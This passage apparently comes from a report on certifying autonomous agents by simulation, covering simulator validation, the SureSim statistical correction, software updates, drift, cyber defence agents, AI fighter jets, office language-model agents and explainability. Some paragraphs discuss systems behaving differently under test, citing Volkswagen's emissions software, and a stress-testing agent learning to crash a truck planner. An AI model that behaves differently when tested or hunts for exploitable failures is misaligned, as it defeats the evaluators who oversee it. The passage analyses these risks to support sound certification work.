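Trained simulators are also harder to check. An ordinary simulator contains a number for the grip of wet asphalt, which an engineer can compare with a measurement. In a trained simulator, any information about grip is spread across the weights, much like the taxi's reasons for braking. One opaque system is then used to test another, and the two may share a weakness. If a company trains both on footage from the same fleet, and that footage contains few children carrying large boxes, the simulator may generate such children too rarely or make them too easy to see. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend testing on data that neither network was trained on.

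They also warn that a model that matches its recordings well can still be wrong once the taxi does something the recorded car did not. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) adds that video models remain prone to hallucination. For example, a generated child might walk behind a van and never reappear. If the model produces only images, another program may have to infer from them whether the taxi hit anyone, whereas an ordinary simulator tracks everyone's position.

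The rarest scenes are the hardest to validate because there are almost no real recordings to compare them with. A generated scene of a flood can still help disprove a safety claim if it exposes a fault that engineers recognise as genuine.

A trained simulator can still be used even if it is opaque, because a developer can judge it by its results, comparing enough of its runs with real ones. A certifier might judge the taxi in the same way.

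### What ISO/PAS 34506 assesses

In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published the first international scheme for qualifying simulators that test automated vehicles. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* says that ISO/PAS 34506:2026 assesses a simulator at three levels: its performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it.

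For the robotaxi, performance would include whether the simulated car stops where the real one does, and whether its camera loses contrast in low sun as the real camera does. The development process would include where the friction values came from and how the makers check each new version. Usage would include whether the testers used the simulator only in conditions it had been validated for and chose the right settings.

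A simulator that performs well can still be used incorrectly. Verma and colleagues' software rejected six complete sets of simulated trials because the virtual camera was at the wrong height. The mistake did not show in the scores, and the team found it only because the software compared the settings of every run.

The standard can support applications for approval under the new UN rules, which a later section covers. A policy lead at Wayve welcomed it and hoped it would expand to cover the latest advances in simulation, which suggests that it does not yet fully suit trained simulators. The standard also qualifies the simulator, while a certificate applies to a particular agent. To measure the gap between that agent's simulated and real success rates, a developer has to run it both in simulation and in the real world.

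### How a few real trials correct many simulated ones

Badithela and colleagues offer a way of doing this called SureSim. Let *Y* be the result of a real trial, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let *f* be the simulated result for the same situation. The developer wants the average of *Y*. For any simulator, good or bad,

average of *Y* = average of *f* + average of (*Y* − *f*).

The developer can estimate the average of *f* cheaply from a large number *N* of simulated runs. The average of (*Y* − *f*) measures the simulator's bias, and the developer estimates it from a small number *n* of situations tried in both worlds:

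estimate = (1/*N*) × the sum of *f* over the simulated runs + (1/*n*) × the sum of (*Y* − *f*) over the pairs.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, as long as the pairs and the simulated runs come from the same distribution of situations. In the main version of SureSim, the developer simulates all *n* + *N* situations and picks *n* of them at random for real trials, so the first average also includes the simulated result from each pair.

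Suppose the taxi succeeds in 96 per cent of 10,000 simulated encounters. In 100 separate paired trials, it succeeds in 95 per cent of the simulated runs and 90 per cent of the real ones. The simulator overstates the success rate by 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 96 − 5 = 91 per cent.

The precision depends on how often the pairs disagree. If the simulated runs are separate from the pairs, the variance of the estimate is

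Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*.

Suppose six encounters succeeded only in simulation and one succeeded only in reality, which makes seven disagreements. The variance of *Y* − *f* is then 0.07 − 0.05² = 0.0675. The variance of the real results alone is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the term for the 10,000 simulated runs is negligible. The corrected estimate therefore has about three quarters of the variance of an estimate from the 100 real trials alone. Without the simulator, the developer would have needed about 133 real trials to get the same variance.

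The variance would fall to about half with only five disagreements, but with eleven it would be higher than for the real trials alone, so the developer would do better to ignore the simulator.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on two policies for a robot arm that picks up objects. One policy had learned only to pick up a tomato, and they tested it on other objects. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a virtual copy of each from a single photograph. Each comparison used 60 paired evaluations and up to 700 or 2,100 additional simulations.

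| Policy | Average real score | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, without the hardest position | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The saving is smaller than the variances suggest, partly because SureSim's intervals are valid for small samples and the corrected values can span a wider range than the real scores. Adding simulations helps only up to a point. For π₀ with four starting positions, the intervals stopped shrinking after about 500 extra simulations, because the 60 pairs limited how precisely the researchers could estimate the bias.

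The guarantee also depends on the extra simulated objects resembling the real ones. The researchers took the extra objects from a separate online collection and removed those unlike any in the real set. π₀ still scored 0.82 on the virtual copies of the real objects and 0.77 on the extra ones, so the extra objects may have been somewhat harder. The correction for the simulator's bias does not remove a difference between the two sets of objects.

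A related method, control variates, weights the simulated results according to how closely they track the real ones. In the taxi example, the best weight is about 0.74, which changes the estimate to 90.7 per cent and lowers the variance from 75 to 71 per cent of the variance from real trials alone. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention Sim2Val, which applies control variates to driving. Badithela and colleagues caution that a control-variate procedure for self-driving does not guarantee its stated confidence in small samples. In their tests, adding simulations could make its intervals contain the true value less often.

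### What a few hundred matching pairs leave open

In the last row of the table, the robot nearly always succeeded, so the simulator had few real failures to predict. An agent ready for certification should also fail rarely. When failures are rare, the variance of the real results is roughly the failure rate, and the variance of the differences between real and simulated results is roughly the disagreement rate. SureSim therefore saves trials only if the simulator disagrees with reality less often than the agent fails.

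Suppose a developer runs 300 paired encounters and finds no disagreement at all. By the same 3/*n* rule as for a clean record, the disagreement rate may still be as high as 1 per cent. Let *d* be the chance that an encounter is safe in simulation but ends in a failure on the road. The real failure probability *q* and the simulated one *p* then satisfy

*q* ≤ *p* + *d*.

Even if a billion simulated runs showed that *p* was practically zero, the 300 pairs would not rule out a *q* as high as 1 per cent. To reduce the limit on *d* to one in a million, the developer would need 3 million pairs without a disagreement. Each of those pairs includes a real trial, which is safe if the simulated one is. Three million safe real trials would support the claim without any simulation.

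Running 3 million real trials is not feasible. Once their track was ready, Fremont and colleagues needed eight people and half a day for about 25 runs. At 50 runs a day, 3 million would take about 164 years.

A developer might not notice the problem, because 300 identical pairs give *Y* − *f* a measured variance of zero. The simple formula then gives almost no error for the corrected estimate. SureSim's small-sample intervals avoid this mistake by staying wide when there are few pairs. Conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a range for the next one, has a similar limit. With 300 pairs, the strongest guarantee it can give for a limited range is 300 in 301, or 99.7 per cent.

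### Assumptions that would support a stronger claim

The developer can estimate a one-in-a-million failure rate from a few hundred pairs of simulated and real tests only by making an assumption about the simulator's errors that the pairs alone cannot confirm.

The most useful assumption is a firm limit on the error. If the real taxi never needs more than 6 metres beyond its simulated stopping distance, every simulated stop with more than 6 metres to spare is safe in reality. Engineers can support such a limit by measuring the grip of worn tyres on many wet surfaces and using mechanics to calculate the longest stop. These tests are much cheaper than staging encounters, and the calculation covers stops that nobody has tried. No comparable calculation exists for the trained network that has to recognise the child, because a minor change to an image can alter what it detects.

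A developer could instead assume that the differences between real and simulated stopping points follow a known curve, such as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 centimetres. A margin of two metres would then be five standard deviations, and the taxi would overshoot it about once in 3.5 million stops. But 300 trials would produce, on average, less than one error beyond three standard deviations, so they could show that the curve is wrong near the middle but could not confirm that it is right at five standard deviations. The assumption also makes more sense for braking, where errors grow gradually, than for perception, where the network either detects the child or does not.

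It would also help if simulation and real trials disagreed only in near misses, because the developer could then use the real trials for encounters with little simulated clearance and trust the simulation for the rest. Fremont and colleagues found a mismatch in an encounter with a simulated clearance of 5.85 metres, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. Checking it requires running some of the real trials on randomly chosen encounters that looked comfortable in simulation.

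Wright and colleagues suggest borrowing the testing pyramid from aerospace, where engineers run many tests on materials, fewer on components and very few on the complete aircraft. For the taxi, a developer could compare the simulated camera with millions of recorded images, the simulated brakes with thousands of real stops, and the complete simulated car with a few hundred staged encounters. This yields far more evidence about each part than whole-car trials could, but the developer must assume that simulated parts that are accurate separately are also accurate together. Lambertenghi and colleagues doubt that this always holds, because timing, feedback and errors that occur together can affect the whole system. They propose experiments that introduce errors one at a time and together to see whether they add up, cancel or grow. This is harder with an end-to-end system, which may not let an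 engineer compare simulated and real values at any stage between the camera images and the car's path.

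## Agents that change and surroundings that respond

Even if the robotaxi's maker has run enough tests, chosen the right encounters and checked its simulator against real streets, the evidence covers only one version of the software in the city as it was during the tests. The fourth premise is that neither the software nor the city changes afterward. This premise can fail if the maker updates the software, the agent keeps learning after its release, the surroundings gradually change, or other people adapt to the agent.

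### How much evidence survives an update

Engineers guard against bad updates with regression testing, which means rerunning old tests on the new version. Such tests are meant to catch faults like the one in Waymo's 2025 release that made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

Passing them carries over less of the old evidence than one might expect. Let *c* be the chance that the new version fails in an encounter that the old one handled safely. Then

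*p*(new) ≤ *p*(old) + *c*.

Suppose 3 million clean runs had put the old version's failure probability below one in a million, and the new version then passes 10,000 runs picked at random from the same campaign. By the 3/*n* rule, *c* could still be as high as three in 10,000, so the upper limit on the new version's failure probability is about 300 times higher than the old one. The 10,000 new runs would have given the same limit without the old results. A real regression suite may support even less, because it often consists of past failures and awkward cases rather than a random sample.

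This hardly matters for simulated runs, since the 1,000 fast simulators can repeat all 3 million in under two hours. Real-world evidence is much harder to replace.

| Evidence about the old version | Its use after an update |
|---|---|
| Simulated runs | None directly, but the maker can repeat them cheaply |
| How often children step out between vans | Carries over, unless the new version drives in a way that changes how people behave |
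| Measurements of tyres and brakes | Carry over if the hardware is the same |
| Paired real and simulated trials | Doubtful, because the new network may respond differently to rendered images |
| Driving on real roads | Carries over only where the new version would have acted as the old one did |

The maker can keep using part of the road record by replaying it through the new version. Suppose the fleet has recorded a million real encounters without a collision. Given the recorded sensor data, the new version issues the same commands as the old one throughout 999,000 encounters, so those encounters would have ended the same way. The versions differ in a share *s* of encounters, here 0.1 per cent. If the new version fails in a fraction *f* of those, they add *s* × *f* to its failure probability.

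A thousand real trials of such encounters without a failure would put *f* below 0.3 per cent and these encounters' contribution below three in a million. The matching encounters could contribute another three in a million, so the total limit would be six in a million with at least 90 per cent confidence. That is twice the old limit, but it requires a thousand new trials instead of a million.

This works best for hand-written software, where an engineer can change one function and leave most commands unchanged. Retraining a network can shift nearly all of its weights, so few commands will match exactly and the maker has to decide which differences to ignore. Even braking a twentieth of a second later adds 70 centimetres to the stopping distance at 50 kilometres an hour. The recording also stops being useful once the commands diverge, because from then on it shows only what the car's sensors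 picked up under the old version's control.

Frequent releases also give a maker more chances to pass a test by luck. A version whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test at 95 per cent confidence. If the maker submits 20 such versions, each to a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. An authority therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the one it is asked to approve.

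### Learning, drift and adaptation

An agent that learns on the job changes without a new software release. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses note that an autonomous system may modify its own logic after fielding, and argue that ordinary testing cannot cover every situation it might face. Two taxis that were identical when built could drive differently after a year in different districts, and one approval for both would be hard to justify.

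A maker can avoid this by switching learning off in the vehicle and treating each retraining as an update. A later section covers how the new UN vehicle rules treat such learning. A language-model agent that keeps notes from one task to the next is harder to freeze, because the notes can change what it does even when its weights stay the same.

Drift can raise the failure rate of an agent that has not changed. Suppose the taxi fails once in 10,000 encounters with delivery robots, and the city had no such robots when the maker tested the taxi. Once the robots account for 1 per cent of encounters, they add one failure per million encounters, which doubles the rate of a taxi that used to fail once in a million. The authority would have to observe about 5 million encounters for a 50 per cent chance of noticing the increase.

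In adaptation, the agent itself causes its surroundings to change. If a child steps out between vans once in 1,000 hours and the taxi fails in one such encounter in a million, it hits a child once in a billion hours. If children learn that robotaxis always yield and step out five times as often, it hits one every 200 million hours, although its failure rate per encounter has not changed.

Attackers are worse because they look for the agent's failures on purpose. A failure that ordinary traffic produces once in a million encounters can happen every time if somebody knows how to cause it. Finding one may not take long. Warner and colleagues' stress-testing agent needed 1,000 training runs to learn how to crash a truck planner that had survived 2,000 ordinary runs. A low failure probability is therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker, and it matters more whether the agent has a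 failure that the attacker can find and trigger.

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a guide for military testers, recommends measuring how quickly adversaries can develop ways to exploit a system and how quickly its developers can counter them. These measures are more useful than a fixed failure rate, but they reflect the developer's organisation as much as the agent, and a simulation campaign cannot provide them.

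Test results can mislead even if neither the product nor its surroundings change, because the product may behave differently under test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and turned on full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. Repeating the laboratory test, however many times, would not have revealed it. In general, past trials cannot rule out behaviour that begins only after testing.

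### Cyber defence agents

A cyber defence agent protects a computer network by, for example, isolating an infected machine or locking out a user. It has to act quickly. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives the example of a power grid that may have to cut off a compromised substation within milliseconds, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer.

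Researchers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated network and adjusts itself to earn more reward. They call the simulators gyms. Government research bodies built several between 2021 and 2023, including CybORG in Australia, Yawning Titan in Britain and CyGIL in Canada. The American gym FARLAND came from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and the National Security Agency.

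Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a report for CSET at Georgetown University and CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute, and found that the simulated networks were very simple. In one competition that used CybORG, the network had 13 computers, and the simulator treated each as a black box in one of a few states between clean and infected. An agent received 62 observations and could choose from 158 actions, of which the winner considered only 36. A real network of just ten computers, with ten programs each and ten security settings per program, would give 1,000 possible actions.

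These agents can be run many times in simulation. Lohn and colleagues measured about 4 milliseconds for choosing an action and simulating its result, so a million steps take little more than an hour. The weakness was in the fourth premise, because the agents fitted their training scenario so closely that they struggled when the attacker changed tactics or the network changed slightly. It was also unclear how an agent could protect a newly added computer, because the structure of its neural network was set before training and determined what it could observe and do. On that evidence, adding one computer might require training and certifying a new agent.

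The attackers in the competition followed a playbook written by the competition's designers, so a good score measured how the agents did against that playbook. Real attackers can study the defence. Lohn and colleagues warn that an agent running on the machines it protects would probably be easy to steal and reverse engineer. They reported in 2023 that nobody had yet put an autonomous cyber defence system into operational use.

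Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, or ARCD, has since tried a six-phase test process for such agents. QinetiQ, the defence company that evaluated the agents, described the process in April 2025. Other companies trained the agents in a simulator called PrimAITE, and QinetiQ moved the best one to PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment. Both imitate a military communications network with ordinary users, two types of attacker and four mission objectives.

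The evaluators scored how well the network supported those objectives, first with no attack and no defence, then under attack, and then with the agent trying to restore it. They also measured the harm an agent did when nobody was attacking. This is a good test because most networks are free of serious attacks most of the time, and an agent that keeps isolating healthy machines could do more damage than an intruder.

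Comparing the two environments showed that their builders had configured them differently, and suggested that more varied training would make the agents more robust. QinetiQ's account includes no failure rates. It lists acceptance frameworks (agreed rules for deciding when an agent is good enough) among the work still to do.

In July 2026, Yazdinejad and colleagues still described fully agentic cyber defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage. Automatic responses at machine speed were already in use, but most followed predefined rules, and only some systems adapted to the situation. Grid operators typically don't let software change safety-critical parts, such as a protective relay's logic, without a person's authorisation. Yazdinejad and colleagues expect people to approve an agent's limits in advance and reconstruct its decisions from logs afterwards. Certifiers would therefore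 need to test the limits as well as the agent.

### Fighter aircraft

In August 2020, an agent from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor provides.

DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In 2023, an AI agent flew it in mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026). Safety pilots stay aboard during its tests. DARPA said in 2024 that the team had changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Such changes are sensible during development, but they mean that the flights do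 not count as 21 trials of one system.

The flights have become more demanding. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May 2024 an AI-controlled F-16 carried the Air Force secretary at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing a crewed jet. In 2026, AI agents used an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). This brings the tests closer to real combat, where the agent has to find its opponent first. Even if all 27 intercepts succeeded, were independent and used the same software, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about one in ten.

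DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The safety record of such flights reflects both the agent and the pilot watching it. One purpose of the programme is to prepare for uncrewed aircraft, which will have no pilot aboard to take over. The programme's outgoing manager said that many hard questions remained about how trustworthy combat AI would be in the confusion of real war. An enemy would deliberately add to that confusion and would have good reason to behave differently from the opponents in the tests.

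American rules for autonomous weapons partly address this. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) applies to their design, testing and use. It requires testing and requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon begins to operate in unintended ways, according to its entry in the AGORA policy database, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Senior officials must also approve some weapons, and an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials considered.

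In principle, this covers updates, drift and adaptation. Much depends on what counts as a substantial difference, because a small amount of retraining can change a network's behaviour in unexpected ways. The review has also rarely been used. When the new version of the directive came out, Breaking Defense (2023) noted that a Pentagon spokesperson had said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive most of it for urgent military need.

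The 2023 rules may not last. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that revoked earlier limits the administration considered too restrictive (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, although there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied personnel from unintended harm after such a quick revision (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*).

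### Language-model agents in offices

A Vietnamese bank tried out an agent that checks new customers against sanctions lists, running it in shadow mode alongside the normal process. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations list because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese ones. A simulated test then exposed the faulty rule. Tuan and Sanyal (2026) use the case in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* to argue that businesses should test such agents in simulation before relying on them.

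The proposed certification process starts with a written description of what the agent may do, in which subject areas, under which regulations and with how much independence. A program then generates test scenarios from a formal description of the industry's rules. If banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, for example, it generates transactions just above and just below that amount. Based on the results, the agent receives a "trust certificate" marked approved, conditional or rejected. The certificate applies to one specific version of the agent.

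Tuan and Sanyal tried the method in four industries, with 1,800 scenarios and 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios generated from the formal rules covered 48.3 per cent of the requirements, compared with 33.1 per cent for scenarios built around imaginary users. A requirement counted as covered if a scenario tested it, whether or not an agent would pass. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that the method did not do significantly better than asking a language model to write the tests.

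Tying the certificate to one version is the right response to updates, but versions of an office agent are hard to define. A business often rents the underlying model from another company, which may change or withdraw it. The agent's instructions, the documents it reads and the programs it operates also change, sometimes daily.

Even an unchanged agent may not repeat what it did in the test, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Trying each task only once can't show whether an agent fails on particular tasks or at random. Suppose two agents each complete 97 of 100 test tasks on a single try. The first always fails the same three tasks and completes the rest, so the business can leave those three to its staff. The second has a 3 per cent chance of failing any task on each try. If it tried every task five times, it would succeed all five times on only about 86 of them.

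The difference between passing once and succeeding every time matters for certification, because an agent that gets a daily task right 97 per cent of the time will nearly always pass a single test but will fail about once a month.

Trials of office agents can also affect the world outside the test. An agent with live internet access might place a real order or change a real customer's record. The developer can prevent this by cutting off internet access during the tests.

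That makes the tests safer but less realistic. An agent that works on the web will use real websites, but its tests have to use imitations. The developer then needs evidence that the imitations are accurate, as the robotaxi's maker does for its simulated streets, and websites change much faster than streets.

### Approving narrow uses first

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an authority approve an agent for particular uses in particular contexts and revise those approvals as evidence arrives, rather than give a single verdict on a finished product. Engineers first model the agent and its surroundings and test the agent in the laboratory. They then try it in realistic but controlled conditions, where they look for hard cases. Finally, customers use it under close monitoring, which the authority gradually relaxes. An agent can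 return to an earlier stage whenever the evidence contradicts the model.

Their example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its radio connection, and might land on a delivery robot. They model the streets as a grid, with one probability that the drone loses the connection and another that it regains it. If the two probabilities are equal, the drone completes its delivery without an incident at least about 93 per cent of the time. If tests show that the probabilities differ, the engineers recalculate. They might allow flights only where the chance of losing the connection is at most 15 per cent. The drone could then perhaps fly in the suburbs, but not in the city until someone installs more signal towers or gives it a better radio. In a city with safe landing places on roofs, the drone could avoid the robot even with a poor signal, though it might have to wait a long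 time and run down its battery.

Bakirtzis and colleagues compare dynamic certification to how the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, first for limited uses under careful oversight and then for broader uses as studies and monitoring support them. They call the drug approval process an "existence proof" that dynamic certification can work, but concede that the same procedures would not suit software.

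The comparison with drug trials is weakest for software updates. A drug is the same substance in the early trials and ten years later, so every patient adds to the evidence about it. A robotaxi that receives new software every month builds up such a record only if its maker can show that most of its behaviour has stayed the same. Drug trials also usually have a control group and volunteers who have agreed to the risk, whereas people near a robotaxi, such as a child standing between two vans, have not agreed to it.

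The drone example also depends on a model that people can read. Engineers compute the drone's route from the model and assume that its low-level controller flies it safely between points, so they know which probabilities matter. Nobody can write down such a model for a network that steers from camera images. Bakirtzis and colleagues argue, plausibly, that an agent that behaves unsafely in a simple grid is unlikely to be safe in the real world, but safe behaviour in the grid does not establish that an agent will be safe outside it. Porter and colleagues write that black-box systems prevent testers from drawing inferences about untested scenarios, and widening an approval requires such inferences. As Zhao and colleagues' calculations for a second city showed, an assessor who is only fairly sure that the new place is no more dangerous may need more clean miles there than in the first.

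Porter and colleagues propose their own version of staged approval for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. They would treat such a system like a medical resident, who learns every skill but starts with the least risky ones under supervision. While doing its limited job, the system would record what it would have done with the riskier powers it does not yet have. Testers would use these records to decide when to extend its authority.

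Shadow mode, in which an agent's decisions are recorded but not carried out, produces evidence from real situations without the risk. It works well when nobody would have reacted to the decision. A bank, for example, can check each of its agent's shadow decisions against the sanctions list. But when a taxi records that it would have pulled out, the record does not show whether the oncoming driver would have braked. A period of limited use also reveals little about attackers, who have little reason to study an agent that protects one small network and far more reason once it protects a thousand.

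## Whether a certificate also needs reasons

Suppose all four premises hold for the robotaxi, and the authority can be confident that the taxi hits a child in fewer than one encounter in a million. The authority still would not know why the taxi brakes for children, or why it occasionally fails to. How much that matters depends on why people want an explanation.

### Four jobs for an explanation

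An explanation can justify confidence about untested situations. If an engineer could show that the taxi brakes for any solid object above a certain size, whatever its colour, nobody would have to test it with every colour of coat. Explanations also help engineers find and repair faults. If they know that the taxi hit a child because it can't pick out a grey coat against a grey van, they don't have to guess what to fix.

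A person who can overrule the agent may need to know its reason before deciding whether to step in. After a crash, an explanation can help settle who was responsible. If the taxi failed to detect the child because a garage had mounted its camera crookedly, the garage may be to blame, but if the network had never learned to recognise children carrying boxes, the fault is more likely the maker's. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

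| Job | Who needs the explanation | When |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence beyond the tested cases | Certifiers | Months before the decision |
| Repair | Engineers | Days or weeks after a failure |
| Intervention | Supervisors and users | Before the action takes effect |
| Responsibility | Courts, insurers and victims | Months or years after a crash |

The explanation has to be available in real time only for intervention. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides oversight similarly, into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Investigators can take as long as they like, provided the data were kept. A later section covers the recorders that the law requires.

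In the example of the parked vans, a remote supervisor would not have time to read even a perfect explanation, so the machine itself has to be safe. When a bank's agent holds a suspicious payment for an hour, a clerk has time to read the agent's reasons and release the money. It makes sense to demand real-time reasons for decisions that can wait, but robotaxis are hard to certify because of the decisions they must make immediately.

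### The argument that explanation is necessary

The case for requiring an explanation before certification usually runs like this:

1. A developer can test only a finite number of situations.
2. To predict what the agent will do in the others, the developer must know why it acts as it does.
3. Only an explanation supplies that knowledge.

If all of this is right, no simulation campaign can justify a certificate by itself, however large it is.

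Tests are finite, but predicting untested cases does not always require knowing why the agent acts. A pollster who interviews 1,000 randomly chosen voters can estimate how millions will vote without knowing their reasons. Similarly, if an agent completes 3 million randomly drawn encounters without a failure, we can infer with 95% confidence that its failure rate across that distribution, including encounters nobody ran, is below one in a million. The calculation does not use the agent's reasons.

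Random sampling supports a claim about the average, however. Suppose one encounter in 5 million involves a child in a wheelchair, and the taxi never recognises such a child. It hits every one, but this adds only 0.2 failures per million encounters, so the taxi can still meet the limit. There is a 55 per cent chance that 3 million random runs would include no child in a wheelchair. An authority could, and probably should, set a separate limit for wheelchair users, but somebody would first have to think of doing so. An account of what the network treats as a person might reveal the problem even if nobody had thought of wheelchair users.

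Sampling also gives no evidence about cases outside the distribution the runs came from, such as a new city or an attacker, but the four premises rule such cases out. Someone who accepts all four premises therefore doesn't need an explanation to be confident about the average failure rate.

The statistical argument doesn't require reasons for the agent's decisions, but the people defending it often need them to establish its premises. Finding every important failure region for importance sampling took some knowledge of how the policy fails, as did limiting the simulator's error for very rare failures and carrying road evidence over to a retrained network.

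An explanation is also not the only possible source of the missing knowledge. British examiners license new drivers after about 40 minutes on the road, with no explanation of what happens in the drivers' brains. They rely on what everyone knows about people, for instance that somebody who notices a child in a red coat will also notice one in a grey coat. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about trained networks, though long experience with them might eventually provide some. A mathematical proof can cover untested inputs without giving a reason that a person could follow. For some purposes, the partial explanations in the next section can cover them too.

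Many explanations would not help with untested cases. "It braked because it detected a child" may be true, but it explains only one decision. A certifier needs an account of the whole policy, like the hand-written braking rule, which determines what the car will do at every distance.

### Relying on things that nobody understands

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. London concluded that insisting on explainable systems could leave patients with less accurate ones. He recommended carefully checking how accurate a system is and restricting it to uses where that accuracy has been shown.

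This is a good argument for certifying agents by their behaviour, but a much weaker one for certifying them by simulation. Doctors learned from treating real patients that lithium works, and regulators do not approve new drugs on the basis of results in simulated patients. Doctors can also usually stop a treatment when a patient reacts badly, but nobody can stop a collision once it has begun.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) ask how scientists can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation that has far too many steps for anyone to check. They call a process opaque to a person if that person does not have access to all the steps of its justification and cannot survey them. Human limits make such opacity unavoidable in most scientific computing.

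Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes the next cup more likely to be good if the machine is reliable, but not if an unreliable machine made the first cup by luck. Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. A certifier does have to know, and Durán and Formanek add that researchers must be able to give reasons for trusting the methods they used to judge reliability.

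They name four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, agreement between differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic, and they consider verification and validation stronger. They give no way to measure how much reliability each source adds.

These sources apply better to the simulator than to the agent it tests. Verification requires a stated mathematical model. A simulator usually has one for braking, but nobody has stated one for how the taxi's network recognises a child. Paired real and simulated trials can still validate the network. Agreement between models helps show that a result is not a quirk of one simulator, but Durán and Formanek note that it does not establish how often the result occurs in the real world, which the certifier wants to know. Whenever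 the maker updates the network, part of its history of successes no longer applies.

Durán and Formanek also discuss the philosopher Julian Newman, who takes opacity to be a symptom of poor software engineering, since well-structured programs are not opaque. They reply that good engineering also hides details on purpose, so that a programmer can use a component without looking inside it. Even if Newman is right about ordinary software, better structure would not make a trained network's weights readable.

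The generality problem, a long-standing objection to reliabilism, is more serious for certifiers. One decision to brake is an instance of many processes, such as braking, braking in rain, and braking in rain for a child in a grey coat. Each has its own success rate, and reliabilism does not determine which one counts. For example, the taxi is very reliable in encounters with children but completely unreliable in encounters with the child in the wheelchair. Durán and Formanek also leave open where the chain of justification ends, since every method of checking reliability needs support of its own.

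### A safer car or one that people understand

In Robohub's *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?* (2017), Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, compared two hypothetical cars. After the best available testing, the explainable car has a safety incident every 100,000 miles and the unexplainable one every 150,000. Over 300 million miles, the explainable car would have 3,000 incidents and the other 2,000. Templeton thought it would be "insane" to require the explainable car by law, because it would hurt more people.

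Much depends on how quickly each car improves. Engineers can retrain the unexplainable car not to repeat a particular error, but Templeton concedes that they can't be sure they have removed similar ones. Suppose repairs cut the explainable car's incident rate by 10 per cent a month and the other car's by 2 per cent, and both fleets drive equal distances each month. The explainable car has the lower rate from the sixth month, and the two fleets' total incidents are equal after a year. If both cars improve at the same speed, the unexplainable car always has the lower rate. Templeton is unsure whether explanations would speed up repair.

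When Templeton posted the same piece on the blog 4brad, one reader replied that a death may be easier to bear if the family knows why it happened. Another thought that people simply want somebody to blame. Templeton accepted that safety is not the only reason to want explanations, but objected to "deliberately sacrificing safety for comfort".

The choice also assumes that somebody knows both rates. That is reasonable for incidents this frequent, since nearly 6 million miles of driving by each car would give an even chance of showing which is safer, at the 5 per cent significance level. If the rates were instead one death per 100 million miles and one per 150 million, each car would have to drive nearly 6 billion miles. An authority would almost certainly have to decide before the cars had driven that far, and a trustworthy explanation could be the best evidence it had.

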